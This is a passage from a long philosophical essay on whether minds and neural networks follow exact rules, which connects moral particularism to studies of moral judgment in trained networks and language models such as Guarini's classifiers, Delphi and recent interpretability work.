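There is also a mathematical argument that transformers follow exact rules. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that for every transformer of a certain kind, a single logical formula gives the same answer as the transformer on every text. These transformers have fixed weights and give yes-or-no answers, although the result also holds for predicting the next token. Their numerical precision, measured in digits, grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so each doubling of the text adds at most a fixed number of digits.

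Ordinary logic can say that something is true of some position in a text, or of every position. Merrill and Sabharwal's formulas can also say that it is true of at least half the positions. With this addition, a short formula can pick out the texts that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's:

*At least half the tokens are a, at least half are b, and no b comes before an a.*

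The text "aaaabbbb" satisfies the formula. The text "aaabbbbb" doesn't, because only three of its eight tokens are a, and "baaaabbb" doesn't because it begins with a b. Transformers need the extra vocabulary because an attention head can spread its attention over the whole text, which lets it take something like a vote. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) explains that ordinary first-order logic is enough for simpler transformers with "hard" attention, but not for those with "soft" attention. (Soft attention has nothing to do with soft laws. A vote among tokens has an exact result.)

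To prove the theorem, Merrill and Sabharwal show that circuits of simple gates can simulate each component of a transformer. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the number with a threshold. They connect these circuits into one that simulates the whole transformer, and use a known equivalence between such circuits and formulas of this logic.

Aizawa could welcome this theorem, because his tables need a row for every input, while one finite formula covers texts of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal say that the theorem challenges a rigid division between symbolic and neural models. But it doesn't establish a representation-level rule, because it also applies to a transformer with random weights. Such a transformer represents nothing, so its formula can't be a rule about what it represents. The fact that a trained model has such a formula is therefore no evidence that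 the model processes representations by rules.

The formula's basic statements are about tokens, for example that the token at position 12 is "diet". But a text can convey that Maria is on a diet without using that word, for instance by mentioning that she has to fit into a wedding dress by June, or by being in French. A rule about thoughts would cover all these texts with one condition, while a formula about tokens might need a different clause for each. The formula would also have to reproduce the work of every weight in the model, and a large language model has billions. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that formulas could make models easier to interpret, because each part of a formula states a condition on the text. That may be true of short formulas, but with long ones someone would still have to find out which conditions go together because they mean the same thing.

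The theorem covers only a single pass through the transformer. The proof no longer works if the model adds its own output to the text and processes it again, as current language models do whenever they generate more than one token, including when they write out their working before they answer.

### A test for softness

To find out whether a model's laws are soft, researchers would need a law that usually holds, a supply of exceptions and a way to identify their causes. Suppose a language model reads short stories about people like Maria and predicts what they will do next. The law to test could be that when the model represents someone as wanting a beer and believing there is one in the refrigerator, it predicts that she will go to the refrigerator. The test would have five steps:

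1. Find the activation patterns for the desire and the belief, and change them to confirm that they affect the prediction.
2. Run the model on a large and varied set of stories, and collect those in which both patterns are present but the model predicts something else.
3. Look for the cause of each exception. If the model's representation of a diet is responsible, removing it should restore the usual prediction, and adding it to an ordinary story should produce the exception. An exception that no such change explains may be a glitch, which a quasi-exceptionless law allows.
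4. Add conditions to the law that cover the exceptions found so far, and test the refined law on new stories.
5. Repeat this, and record how quickly the remaining exceptions disappear.

No experiment can prove that a law's list of exceptions is endless, but the rate at which exceptions disappear as conditions are added would be good evidence. Suppose the original law fails in 200 out of 1,000 stories. If ten added conditions reduce the failures to 20, and ten more reduce them to 2, the law is nearly exact and fits on a page. If instead ten conditions reduce the failures to 100, a hundred reduce them to 50, and each further halving takes ten times as many conditions, it would take ten million to get below 2. Traditional psychologists expect something like the first result, and Horgan and Tienson should expect something like the second.

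The test would be unfair to classicism if it allowed only "unless" clauses as refinements. A classicist might propose a formula that gives each consideration a strength and combines the strengths, as the bag of heuristics does. If a short formula like this correctly predicted the model's output for new stories, the law would be exact even if a great many considerations could matter. The researchers should look hard for such a formula, given how long the rule for modular multiplication went unnoticed. They should also limit its length, so that it doesn't just restate the model's weights.

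As another check, they would need to keep all the representations they had identified and replace everything else in the activations with activations from another story. If the prediction changed, either they missed a relevant representation or different realizations of the same thought have different effects. Only the second would mean that exact rules fail for a reason unrelated to competing considerations.

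None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed here ran this whole test, although several did parts of it. Kantamneni and Tegmark carried out the first step for numbers, but their interventions used only sums that the model got right, so they had no exceptions to explain. Lindsey and colleagues changed representations and checked the effects, but on prompts where their method had already worked. Nikankin and colleagues came closest to the third step in 2024, when they compared right and wrong sums, but they measured how strongly the neurons supported the right answer, not whether some other representation had interfered.

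The workspace experiments of 2026 are a good starting point, because swapping one concept for another often failed to produce the intended answer. Researchers could check whether another active representation had kept the original answer in place in the failed swaps. If removing that representation made the swap succeed, they would have the first item on a list of exceptions and could start finding out how long the list is.

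## Does a mind without moral rules show that morality cannot be codified?

Moral judgment looks like a good place to find soft laws. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith describe how a verdict can change as information comes in. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the action wrong. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and judge it right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and judge it wrong again. Like the beer law, "Breaking promises is wrong" has exceptions, and those exceptions can have exceptions too.

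Moral particularism is the view that sound moral judgment does not depend on exceptionless moral principles. Its opponents, the generalists, think it does depend on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* suggests that the strongest defensible version of the view allows some true moral principles but treats them as crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and that might even lead her into error.

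Horgan and Tienson's theory does not prove particularism, because it is a theory of how people judge rather than of what is right. Even if a good judge has no exact rules in her head, there could still be an exact moral code for someone to write down.

### McDowell's virtuous person

John McDowell's classic argument against moral codes, *Virtue and Reason* (1979), treats virtue as a kind of perception. A kind person sees what a situation requires and acts for that reason. She needs more than gentleness towards people's feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that one person has a right, not that another will be upset. Someone who can't tell when this is so is not fully kind, so kindness requires fairness. McDowell extends the argument to all the virtues and concludes that they are aspects of a single sensitivity.

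McDowell agrees with Aristotle that the best generalizations about how to behave hold only for the most part. So in his view, this sensitivity can't consist of knowing general principles, such as "comfort a friend in trouble", and deducing what to do from them and the facts of a situation. However subtle a virtuous person's code was, applying it mechanically would strike her as wrong in some case, even though she hadn't changed her mind about anything. When she misses a pleasant party to talk to an unhappy friend, she sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance could pick out the fact that matters in every case.

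McDowell calls it a prejudice to think that someone who follows no formula is not judging consistently, and he attacks it with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, and then continues with 1004, 1008. Nothing he wrote earlier ruled this out. According to McDowell, our confidence that people won't do this rests on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, not on detecting a mechanism in their minds. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgment is not defective for depending on it too.

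McDowell makes a similar point about teaching. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and then goes on to new cases unaided. This is remarkable, and supposing that the pupil has guessed a universal formula from those few cases makes it no less so.

These arguments remove an objection to the claim that morality can't be codified, but they don't show that the claim is true. The argument about the pupil applies even to "add 2", which has a formula, so we can't use it to distinguish subjects that have a formula from subjects that don't. McDowell's claim that morality has no formula relies on the expectation that every code will eventually get a case wrong. Horgan and Tienson extrapolated in the same way from the cases of the diet and the bomb.

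They would also find it awkward to rely on him, because they explain competence by the shape of a thinker's state space, while he regards a psychological mechanism behind the pupil's behaviour as an idle hypothesis. He allows that a physiological mechanism could give us scientific grounds for predicting what the pupil will write. But the pupil might write 1002 and 1004 while feeling that mere habit had taken over, and we expect more of someone who understands addition than writing the correct numbers.

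### The pattern challenge

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue against particularism from the way people learn moral words. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs their argument in order to answer it:

1. People learn a word such as "wrong" from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that wrong actions have something in common, describable in non-moral terms, and that people have latched on to it.
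4. So there is a pattern in wrong actions, though it may be enormously complex and nobody may be able to state it.

The pattern doesn't have to be a single shared feature. Suppose there are only four games. The first two share feature F1, the second and third share F2, and the third and fourth share F3. No feature is common to all four, but each game has F1, F2 or F3. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern too.

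Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that words apply to things because of what those things are like. If someone defends abortion and opposes infanticide, we expect her to point to a difference between the two. They find it incredible that people could apply the word "right" consistently if right actions had nothing in common apart from being right.

Tsu has four replies to the argument about learning. First, he takes from the philosopher Jay Garfield the point that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, yet nobody has produced such a pattern even for "game". Second, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that her subjects recognized robins as birds more quickly than penguins, which suggests that people learn the features of typical birds and not something all birds share. Third, understanding "bird" may consist in knowing generalizations such as "birds fly" and knowing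 what defeats them. Finally, Tsu suggests with McDowell that what unites the cases may lie in us. A Chinese observer may see filial piety in an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not understand why they are pious.

Neural networks weaken the first of these replies, because a network can learn from examples to respond to a pattern that nobody can state briefly. The reply about typical features is also less damaging than it looks. If people count something as a bird when it is similar enough to a typical bird, then all birds share that degree of similarity. Tsu's example of jade has the same problem. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry, but "jadeite or nephrite" is a short and complete specification of what counts as jade.

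However, the challenge establishes only a modest conclusion. A finite brain that gives definite verdicts has some finite description, but this could be as long as a description of all its neurons and need not mention promises or lives. Also, a child who learns from examples is learning how the people around her use the word "wrong". Children in slave-owning families learned from a finite number of cases to condemn people who helped slaves escape, and could extend that judgment to new cases. Their success is evidence of a pattern in their community's judgments, but not of which actions are wrong. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that they mean the pattern in the judgments people would make after enough reflection, but no one has yet learned that pattern from examples.

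### The argument from the frame problem

Horgan connected his theory of the mind with this debate in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009), written with the philosopher Mark Timmons. The paper starts from the difficulty of specifying in advance what will be relevant to a question. Horgan and Timmons conclude that exceptionless general principles do not fully systematize what is right and wrong, and that people can master morality without such a system. They claim only that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for these conclusions.

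The conclusion about people is the better supported of the two. If people form sensible beliefs about dinners and boats without programmable rules, it would be odd if their moral beliefs were different. The conclusion also doesn't require Horgan and Tienson's claim that no program could do what people do, only that a mind could become a good judge of a subject that has no exact principles. This is easy to believe, since networks learn from examples without being given a principle. A good judge doesn't have to acquire exact rules, though she may do so without knowing it, just as the network that learned modular addition acquired exact rules.

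The conclusion about morality is harder to defend. Almost any fact can matter to a moral question. If Ruth promised Omar she would come to dinner and doesn't turn up, whether she has wronged him may depend on whether she knew that the marina's fuel pump was broken. It seems to follow that nobody could complete a list of exceptions to "keep your promises".

Yet a short, exact principle can make an unlimited range of facts relevant. In its simplest form, utilitarianism holds that an action is right if and only if no alternative would produce more happiness. This principle has no exceptions, and any fact can be relevant to applying it, because any fact can affect how happy people will be. A utilitarian deciding whether to break a promise therefore faces the full frame problem. If utilitarianism is true, morality can be codified in one sentence, even if no programmer could write a program that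 applies it well.

Horgan and Timmons could answer that utilitarianism is false because, for instance, it could require framing an innocent man to calm a violent mob. Many philosophers would agree, but that is an ordinary moral argument, and the frame problem adds nothing to it. Horgan and Timmons would also need to reject every other short principle, including those no one has thought of yet.

They could close the gap by adding the premise that what is right depends on how competent judges would respond. Tsu develops a view like this from McDowell's work. If this view is correct, and no exact rule captures the judges' responses, then no exact rule captures what is right either. But utilitarians and many others reject the premise, and a theory of how people think can't establish it.

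### The judge and the truth

How a judge's mind works and whether moral truth has a short exact statement are therefore separate questions, and every combination of answers is possible:

| | Moral truth has a short exact statement | Moral truth has no short exact statement |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge works by exact rules** | A program that adds up happiness, if utilitarianism is true | An official who applies a rulebook mechanically and gets unusual cases wrong |
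| **The judge does not work by exact rules** | A kind person who has never heard of utilitarianism, if it is true and she usually judges as it requires | McDowell's virtuous person |

Horgan and Tienson's theory puts people in the bottom row but doesn't determine which column they belong in. Chess shows that the bottom left cell is a realistic possibility. A position is winning for White if White can force checkmate whatever Black does. That definition is short and exact, but a master can see at a glance that a position is winning without working through every possible reply.

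If a judge were known to be highly reliable, and a long and serious search found no short statement that fitted her verdicts, that would be some evidence that moral truth has no short statement. But we would first have to know that she was reliable, and people who disagree about utilitarianism will disagree about that too.

Particularists often point out that a consideration can count in favour of one action and against another. Having promised to do something is normally a reason to do it, but perhaps not if the promise was to help with a burglary. This doesn't settle whether morality can be codified. The principle "A promise is a reason to act unless the act would be wrong anyway" states exactly when a promise is a reason and when it isn't. Someone can therefore believe that reasons vary in this way and also believe in exceptionless principles.

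### Four senses of "codify"

Leibowitz (2009) lists at least six views called particularism. One is about moral psychology, another is about the nature of reasons, a third denies that exceptionless principles exist, and a fourth denies that anyone could codify morality. To codify a competence is to capture it in general statements, and there are at least four ways to do this. Suppose that Grace is the person her colleagues consult about difficult decisions.

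| Sense of "codify" | What it would mean for Grace | What representations without rules implies |
|---|---|---|
| Stored rule | She remembers a rule such as "never read other people's letters" and consults it | She may have such rules, but no programmable rules govern how she uses them |
| Operative rule | An exact rule produces her verdicts, whether or not she has it in memory | No programmable rule about what she represents does this |
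| Exact specification | Some exact description, of any length, gives her verdict on every case | There is no programmable one in terms of what she represents, but there may be one in terms of her neurons |
| Short usable principle | A colleague could learn it, apply it to new cases and cite it as a reason | No such principle fits all her verdicts, but soft ones may fit most of them |

The theory's boldest claim is about operative rules. It covers stored rules least, since people obviously remember the Ten Commandments or a professional code of conduct. In all four rows, the theory is about how Grace judges and has no implications for whether she is right.

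Distinguishing the four senses also narrows the disagreement between McDowell and his critics. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue for an exact specification, which may be too complex for anyone to state. McDowell mainly denies that there are principles a virtuous person could use as premises, and such principles would have to be short enough to write down. Both views could be true. They still disagree, because McDowell doubts that there has to be a pattern at all. But as Tsu observes, McDowell needs only the weaker claim that there need not be one, while his critics claim that there must be.

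### Are a network's weights a moral code?

Suppose engineers train a network until its moral verdicts are as good as Grace's. Its weights and node-level rules together fix its verdict on every case it can take as input. Someone could reasonably say that the engineers have codified Grace's competence after all, in numbers instead of sentences.

*An alternative account of moral skill* uses a network that recognizes emotions in faces to illustrate how such a skill might be stored. In this network, 4,096 cells with 80 branches each send the image through 327,680 connections to a layer of cells that represents emotions such as happiness. Printed at 500 numbers to a page, the weights of those connections would fill about 650 pages, and those of a language model with 100 billion weights would fill 200 million.

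The usual reply is that nobody could live by such a book. A moral code guides people before they act and helps them justify their actions afterwards. Grace's colleague can learn "never read other people's letters", recognize a new case that it covers, and cite it when someone asks why she left an envelope sealed. She can't do any of this with the fact that connection 200,417 has a weight of −0.31.

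This reply is right about justification but overstates the case about guidance. With enough time or a computer, the colleague could calculate the network's verdict and obey it, which would give her guidance of a sort. But she would not understand why the verdict is correct, or have any way to notice when it isn't. The weights therefore specify the network's verdicts exactly without being a short, usable principle.

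The weights are not a specification of morality, either. A network trained by a bigot has equally exact weights, which fix its verdicts just as completely. If exact weights were enough for a moral code, every trained network would contain one, and finding one in this network would teach us nothing about morality. The weights also can't be identical to a code that the verdicts express, because two networks can agree about every case and have different weights, as the two dog networks did before their extra lesson.

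The answer also depends on what morality is for. *Making Moral Space* is a reply to the philosopher Paul Churchland by someone who shares his picture of the brain as a network that recognizes patterns but disagrees with him about the role of moral discussion. If giving one another reasons is an essential part of morality, a specification that nobody can cite in an argument leaves that part out, however accurate its verdicts are. The omission matters less if morality is mainly a skill of recognizing what to do.

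Researchers might still find a usable moral code by studying a network's weights, as they found the rule a network used for modular addition. But that would be a discovery about that particular network, since having weights does not imply that such a code can be found.

### Principles that nobody recites

Two years before their paper on the frame problem, Horgan and Timmons defended a view that gives moral principles a larger role. *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment* (Horgan and Timmons 2007) responds to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that people usually reach moral judgments through quick, emotional intuitions and invent their reasons afterwards. Horgan and Timmons argue that moral principles help to cause our judgments even when we don't think of them. In their view, the information in a principle is morphological content, part of the standing structure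 of a person's mind, and it operates automatically. Someone who cites the principle later may therefore be reporting a real cause.

Horgan and Timmons illustrate this with an example in *Illuminating Reasons*, their proposal for a book on moral experience. Nicholas, a professor, has an article due tomorrow, and the editors have already given him one extension. As he leaves his office for an afternoon of writing, he sees Tom, a struggling student with a logic exam the next day, coming up the stairs. Nicholas could slip away unseen. He hesitates for an instant, then goes back to his office to help.

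If asked why, Nicholas would say roughly that when a student's future is at stake, it is better, all else being equal, to help than to keep a less important commitment. He would agree that this principle explains his decision but deny that he had recited it to himself. Horgan and Timmons compare this to getting a joke. We need a lot of background knowledge to find a joke funny, and we could answer questions about that knowledge at once, but hardly any of it comes to mind as we laugh.

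If Nicholas's principle were exact, this would be hidden codification. He would have an exact rule built into him, like the coin sorter, and would be a counterexample to representations without rules. Horgan and Timmons avoid this by making the principles soft, meaning that they are defeasible and their exceptions are too varied to systematize. They call the resulting position a qualified form of generalism, and base its account of the mind on Horgan and Tienson's 1996 book. On this reading, the 2007 paper fits well with the 2009 paper, because the earlier paper says that principles are at work in moral judgment and the later one denies only that exceptionless principles capture morality.

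It is less clear how much of Nicholas's decision his principle explains. Horgan and Timmons add many background facts to the story. Tom needs at least a C to graduate, and he has a job waiting for him if he does. He has missed several appointments with Nicholas, but he is immature, not manipulative. A delay of a day or two would annoy the editors, but they could cope. Hardly any of this is in the principle, and with different facts Nicholas might rightly have gone to the library. Most of the explanation lies in whatever makes him sensitive to these facts, and "all else being equal" is just a label for that.

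Perhaps the principle only summarizes what Nicholas usually does, just as a rule about the forecast describes Ben's umbrella habits without governing them. To show that the principle governs his decisions, one would need to find something in him that embodies it. Changing that thing should change his verdicts in the cases the principle covers and leave his other verdicts mostly unchanged.

As evidence for their own view, Horgan and Timmons argued in 2007 that moral experience is "nonjarring", meaning that the reasons we give for a judgment don't clash with our experience of making it. But an invented reason could feel just as natural. The philosopher Christian Miller finds their view more plausible than Haidt's, but warns that it could lead to scepticism about whether we know our own motives. He cites a review of 48 experiments on helping. In those where the other bystanders were actors,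 75% of people helped when they were alone, but fewer than 53% did in a group. In those with groups of real participants, 50% helped when alone and 22% in a group. Few people who hadn't helped would give the presence of others as their reason. If hidden factors like this influence us as automatically as hidden principles do, we can't easily tell whether a factor or a principle moved us.

### Do soft laws undercut particularism?

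Horgan and Tienson's theory gives little support to the claim, which a bold particularist might make, that no part of trained moral competence can be codified, because soft laws are still general. Suppose someone knows only that Grace condemns broken promises, except when keeping them would lead to a death. If this generalization correctly predicts 90 of her next 100 verdicts on promises, it captures a good part of her competence in one line. A colleague could learn it in a minute and would then judge better than someone who hadn't. Even McDowell accepts approximate generalizations, provided the listener understands the "and so on" that comes after the examples.

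Here too, however, we need to distinguish how people judge from what is right. "People judge strangers more harshly than friends" could be a true soft law of psychology, but it isn't a moral principle. So soft psychological laws don't establish that there are soft moral principles, just as the absence of exact psychological laws doesn't establish that there is no exact moral code. Both the generalist and the particularist need a premise connecting psychology to morality.

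Particularists can also accept the generalizations but deny that moral judgment depends on them. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, allows that people become generally competent by learning from particular cases. Smith (2006), in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, reports Dancy's view that a principle can then serve as a "reminder" of the sort of importance a feature can have. Someone who has seen broken promises do harm will look out for them, but she doesn't infer from the reminder that the next broken promise is wrong.

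Tuck (2025) goes further in *Moral Particularism and the Non-Flatness Requirement*. Critics complain that particularism makes the moral landscape "flat", because without principles nothing seems to make pain or promises more important in general than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists have responded by accepting defeasible generalizations, which would do the job that soft laws do for Horgan and Tienson. Tuck argues that this and several similar responses fail because nobody could have complete knowledge of the moral landscape. He thinks nobody needs it either, since people only ever have to decide about the situation they are in, and they can do so by weighing the reasons they find there.

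Tuck is right that Grace can decide about one promise without a theory of all promises, but this is a stronger objection to exceptionless principles than to soft ones. When she weighs a promise against a life today, she draws on what she has learned from earlier cases, so she expects promises and lives to matter in roughly the way they did before. That expectation is a generalization with exceptions. Tuck himself holds that comparison with past cases can't explain how people decide in situations unlike any they have met. If Grace had no general expectations, it would be hard to explain why she notices the promise in an unfamiliar situation and ignores the shoelaces.

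The remaining disagreement is about what would happen if Grace lost the generalization. On Dancy's view, she would lose a convenient reminder but could still judge each case as well as before. On Horgan and Timmons's view, the information that promises matter helps cause her verdicts, so losing it should make her worse at judging promises of every kind. Researchers can't remove one principle from Grace's mind, but they can attempt something like it in a trained network.

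## What have networks trained on moral cases shown?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith asked how anyone could learn right from wrong unless right actions shared a pattern. Jonathan Dancy replied that neural networks might suggest an answer, since a network learns from examples without being given a moral principle. Researchers have since trained networks on moral cases, starting with a few dozen about two people called Jack and Jill.

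### Jack and Jill

Guarini (2006), in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases*, tested Dancy's suggestion with a small network. According to Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, the training set had 22 cases. For example, it counted Jack killing Jill as permissible when he saves innocent lives, but not when he makes a lot of money. The network did relatively well on 38 new cases, though it could become biased against Jack or Jill if the training cases weren't exactly matched between the two. Guarini concluded that a network might be able to classify cases without moral principles, but that "reclassification is more problematic".

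In a later paper, Guarini describes a larger version. Each case consists of an agent, an action (killing or allowing to die), a victim, and some motives and consequences, chosen from six motives and eight consequences. The network receives one phrase at a time through 8 input units. After each phrase, it copies the activations of its 24 hidden units into a working memory, which feeds back into the hidden units along with the next phrase. A single output unit should end at 1 for "permissible" and −1 for "impermissible". Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. It learned much better when he supplied an answer for each part of a case as it came in, instead of one answer at the end.

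Some of the cases came from an argument by the philosopher Judith Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compared this to pregnancy resulting from rape. Some people accept that you may disconnect yourself, which they regard as letting someone die, but reject abortion even after rape, which they regard as killing. Guarini trained the network to give both answers, and it did so in all 66 test cases of the two kinds, 33 of each.

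He then looked at the hidden units, whose activations place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. Along the direction in which the cases differed most, permissible and impermissible cases lay on opposite sides of zero. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible side. Self-defence, escape from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it the other way. In general, the more of these features a case had, the further it moved.

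Guarini interprets this in terms of contributory standards, which specify whether a feature counts for or against an action, though other features can outweigh it. He found that killing and escaping a burden each have an effect of their own, which is evidence against the rival interpretation that killing to escape a burden counts only as an indivisible whole. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although all its training cases had included a motive or a consequence. When Guarini replaced the action with an input the network had never been given, so that only the escape from a burden remained, the network classified the case as permissible.

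This is evidence against Dancy, who rejects contributory standards as well as exceptionless ones. It has less bearing on soft laws. "Killing is impermissible" has exceptions in this network, such as some killings in self-defence, but Guarini chose all the possible motives and consequences himself. No others could matter, so the experiment couldn't have revealed an endless list of exceptions.

Guarini recognizes that real cases are more complicated. Planning a killing usually makes it worse, but in a just war, careful planning may make the killing less bad by keeping it under control. He calls a list of such conditions "surveyable" if it is short enough to use as a premise in deciding what to do. Even if nobody could survey all the conditions that affect *how much* killing counts against an action, people could still use the standard that it does count against it. But if nobody could survey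 the conditions under which killing stops counting against an action at all, they would have no usable standard. So a short statement could capture part of a moral competence even if none could capture the verdicts.

### Why changing a verdict may take principles

One case in Guarini's *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013) represents abortion after rape. In it, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified the case as impermissible, as it had been trained to do. Yet in the hidden-unit space, the case was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

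"Closer" here refers to Mahalanobis distance, which takes a cluster's spread into account. In one dimension, it is the distance from the cluster's centre divided by the cluster's standard deviation. If a point is 3 units from the centre of a cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and 6 units from the centre of another with a standard deviation of 4, its Mahalanobis distances are 3 and 1.5, so it counts as closer to the second cluster. Guarini admits that another measure might give a different result. He says the mismatch arises because killing counts for more in the weights that turn a case's position in the space into a verdict than in the weights that place the case there.

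He suggests that something similar may happen in people. A man who opposes abortion after rape hears about the violinist and is struck by how alike the cases are. To be coherent, he must either change one of his verdicts or identify a difference between the cases that justifies both. The network can do neither, because it can't detect when a case's position conflicts with its verdict, and it can't offer reasons to itself or anyone else.

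The man uses principles when he tries to say what the similarity or difference is. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini treats surveyable contributory standards as attempts to state such similarities and differences. If the man answers that abortion is killing and disconnecting the violinist is not, he relies on the general idea that killing is worse than letting die, and others can test that idea on other cases. But he doesn't need an exceptionless principle, and Guarini has argued at length that arguments from analogy don't contain a hidden one.

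The network's failure only weakly supports this view. It shows that a simple classifier can't revise its verdicts for reasons, not that anything that can must use principles. A particularist could say that the man just sees the two cases in a new light. Current language models can state reasons and change their answers when someone objects, so the limitation doesn't apply to networks in general. As with Nicholas and his student, though, the reason a model gives afterwards may not be what produced the verdict.

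### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that gives a moral verdict on almost any short description in English. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They started with a transformer of 11 billion weights that already had some training on common-sense questions, then trained it on 1.7 million judgments about everyday situations, mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

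Delphi was 92.8% accurate on unseen situations from the same collection, as judged by crowdworkers on a sample of 1,000. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 79.5% without being given any examples. Delphi also handled added context well. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with added context of this sort. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift also matched in 74.5% of cases.

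Training on a thousandth of the data gave 86.9% accuracy on the automatic measure, and training on all of it raised this only to 93.2%. Soft laws would produce a curve like this if a few generalizations covered most cases and the rest were exceptions of many kinds. But most learning systems improve more slowly as they get more data, and disagreement among crowdworkers would also limit the accuracy any system could reach.

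Delphi makes some errors that people rarely make. For example, it had trouble with "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Other errors reflect its sources, as when it called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although people there consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from places such as North Korea. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it disagreed with only 0.2%.

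A short principle against killing would have dealt with the genocide case, so Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid that combines Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. The hybrid breaks a description into parts, collects verdicts on them from Delphi and from the rules, and searches for the most consistent overall answer. It was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged situations that Delphi had misjudged, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones. Ten rules are hardly a complete moral code, so the loss doesn't show that a better set would fail too.

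Delphi's accuracy measures agreement with people, not moral truth, and Jiang and colleagues say they don't necessarily endorse the judgments it learned from. If the crowdworkers share a prejudice, Delphi scores higher by sharing it. Accuracy can also depend on a case's wording. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested classifiers trained on *Moral Stories*, one of Delphi's four sources, and found that they were much less accurate on specially altered versions of the cases.

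Agreement with people also doesn't show how a system works. Shultz's *A Rule Based Model of Judging Harm-doing* describes a program that applies explicit, hand-written moral rules, and its verdicts agreed substantially with those of courts in somewhat difficult cases. Delphi has no hand-written moral rules, yet it too often gives the same verdicts as people.

### Changing one detail at a time

We can learn more about how verdicts depend on the facts by changing one fact and leaving the rest alone. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started with 302 dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule, for instance by killing a gang leader to free hostages. They had the language model GPT-4o write up to three variations of each dilemma, which they then reviewed. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims'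 suffering, and another replaced strangers with family or friends. They gave every version to each of 22 language models 60 times, using three wordings of the question, both orders of the answers, and ten repetitions of each combination.

Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas shifted in the same direction, but they responded more to replacing strangers with family or friends (12.2 points) than to spelling out the benefits (8.3 points). Most models responded most to the benefits.

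These results are averages, which don't show how much an effect varies between dilemmas, and that variation matters for soft laws. Suppose that making the hostages family members raises a model's probability of killing the gang leader, and of breaking the rule in similar dilemmas, by an average of 10 percentage points. The rise could be 10 points in every dilemma, which a short rule could state, or 100 points in one dilemma out of ten and zero in the others, in which case the effect depends on something else about the dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer found that models that usually keep the rules shift about as much as models that don't, but this compares models rather than dilemmas. So we can't tell from their averages what share of a model's verdicts a short rule would predict.

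Morally irrelevant details can also change verdicts. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding such material before a dilemma changes the answers. Negative material generally made helpful choices less likely, and positive material made them more likely. The test-case instructions in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) call for an even smaller change, to a single trivial detail such as the weather or the time of day. If changing the weather changes a verdict, no competing moral consideration explains the exception.

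### Looking for morality inside the models

Researchers have to find the relevant parts of a network before they can test Horgan and Timmons's view by removing a moral principle from it. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for these parts in 14 models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights.

The researchers used 227 pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens. Some pairs differ morally, for example comforting versus mocking a crying child. Others differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a control group differs only in how good a thing or situation is. Five annotators who didn't know the purpose of the study checked what each pair was about. The researchers had already found ten attention heads in each model for which copying the heads' output from one version of a pair to the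 other changed the model's moral answers. They then asked whether these heads mattered more for morality than for manners or prudence.

The heads accounted for the same share of the total effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other standards when the prompt contained the word "morally", and a slightly smaller share for moral pairs when it didn't. Removing the heads weakened the model's preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, whatever the standard. On 400 everyday scenarios from a moral benchmark called ETHICS, removing them reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%.

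The models don't seem to have separate machinery for moral judgment. Many features that looked moral turned out to respond mainly to the word "morally". The models could usually complete "is a matter of" with the annotators' answer, so they do represent what kind of standard is at stake. In eight of the models, Liga and colleagues removed the direction in the activations associated with moral words. In seven of the eight, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts by less or not at all.

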